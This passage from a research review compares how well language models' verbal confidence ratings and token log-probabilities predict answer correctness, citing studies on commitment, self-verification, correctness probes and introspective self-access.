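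### What verbal confidence adds

In the error-detection study, verbal confidence separated correct answers from errors slightly less well than log-probabilities did, with an area under the curve of 0.74 compared with 0.76. If the cached signal were a better-informed check on the answer, verbal confidence should have done better than log-probabilities.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what extra information verbal confidence might carry. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that they would later have to decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In nearly every comparison across four models that answered without reasoning first, verbal confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness. Log-probabilities predicted the decision and correctness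 about equally well, and they predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did, with areas under the curve of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

Verbal confidence could predict whether a model commits to an answer better than whether the answer is correct, even if it were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it had rated below some cut-off, its ratings would predict withholding perfectly, however poorly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly expresses the model's readiness to commit. Four reasoning models showed the same difference between predicting commitment and predicting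 correctness.

Verbal confidence may have predicted which errors Gemma would catch because the rating and the yes-or-no reply expressed the same judgement of the answer, whether or not that judgement was well founded. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found something similar inside four other models. Probes trained to detect correct answers often follow the model's own judgement when it conflicts with actual correctness, ranking wrong answers that the model endorses above correct ones that it rejects. A direction in the activations that tracked self-judgement transferred between mathematics and factual recall in every model, while one that tracked actual correctness did not.

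Self-verification can do better than this. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models choose an answer and then state whether it was true, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence signal. The baseline was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, converted into a probability across the options. The areas for three of the models were as follows:

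| Model | Questions | Baseline | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Science exam | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 7B | Common misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Common misconceptions | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Common misconceptions | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The improvement on science questions is large, but the baseline was barely better than guessing. Phalod found that total log-probability, without averaging, was often a stronger competitor. Rewording the request also changed the result for some models. More generally, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice between verbal and token confidence can depend on how researchers measure them, even when the answers are the same.

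### Applying the four tests

The test for extra information is the only one of the four tests derived from the models of confidence that researchers have run in even roughly the required form.

Verbal confidence seems to add very little information beyond the decision variable. In Kumaran's multiple-choice experiments, log-probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the variance in correctness that all the measures together explained, and the verbal ratings added a median of about 2%. Phalod's result for Qwen 7B appears to show verbal confidence adding information, but a strict test would have to hold the scores of all the options constant, and the weak baseline omits much of the information in those scores.

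Neither result settles the matter for the cached signal. The signal could contain information about correctness that the model doesn't express in words, and the line-break probe's modest success in predicting which corrections would work suggests that it contains some. A second look at the question would explain even a clear pass as well as second-order inference would.

**Effect of the model's own choice.** This test should be easier to run on a language model than on a person, because the record of the model's choice is text. Kumaran and colleagues note that the activations after an answer are the same whether the model generated it or it was pasted into the prompt. But none of the experiments described here changes only that record. The transplants changed the confidence signal but not the record, and the wrong answers written by GPT-4o changed the proposition the model had to judge.

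The closest result comes from earlier work by the group, cited in the same paper. Choosing an answer inflated models' confidence in it and made them overconfident, so a model's choice can affect its confidence. But the overconfidence suggests that models add a fixed bonus to the chosen answer or count the same evidence twice, rather than correctly using the choice as evidence. A model that rereads a question makes much the same errors as it did the first time, so its earlier answer should add little to what it can already work out.

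**Following its own reliability.** No study described here tests whether adding noise inside a model lowers its confidence. Blurring the images made the input worse but left the model unchanged. The steering experiments changed confidence while leaving ability largely unchanged. Between the two extremes of steering, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although it answered far more questions. This is good evidence that a model's confidence can change without a matching change in ability, so it is unsafe to assume that damaging a model would lower its confidence.

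The experiment with GPT-4o's wrong answers varied how plausible the answers were, but not how reliable their source was. Gemma accepted its own mistakes more readily than GPT-4o's plausible ones. This need not reflect favouritism, because the prompt did not indicate who had written an answer, and a model's own mistakes are, by selection, the wrong answers it finds most convincing.

Researchers have also asked whether models have privileged access to their own states. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that, to meet this standard, a model should judge its own state better than another model could from the same prompt and output. For confidence, the evidence is mostly negative. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared how well models from five families predicted the correctness of their own answers and of another model's answers. Models had no consistent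 advantage with their own answers, with or without extra training for the task.

Results on other kinds of self-knowledge are more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. Gemma 3 showed this advantage even though it wrote no reasoning that it could have consulted. But a model may predict itself well simply because nothing resembles it more closely, and an exact copy would have the same advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this objection and accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but does not treat such results as evidence that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. To isolate knowledge of reliability, an experimenter would have to tell the model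 how accurate each source has been, and none of these studies did.
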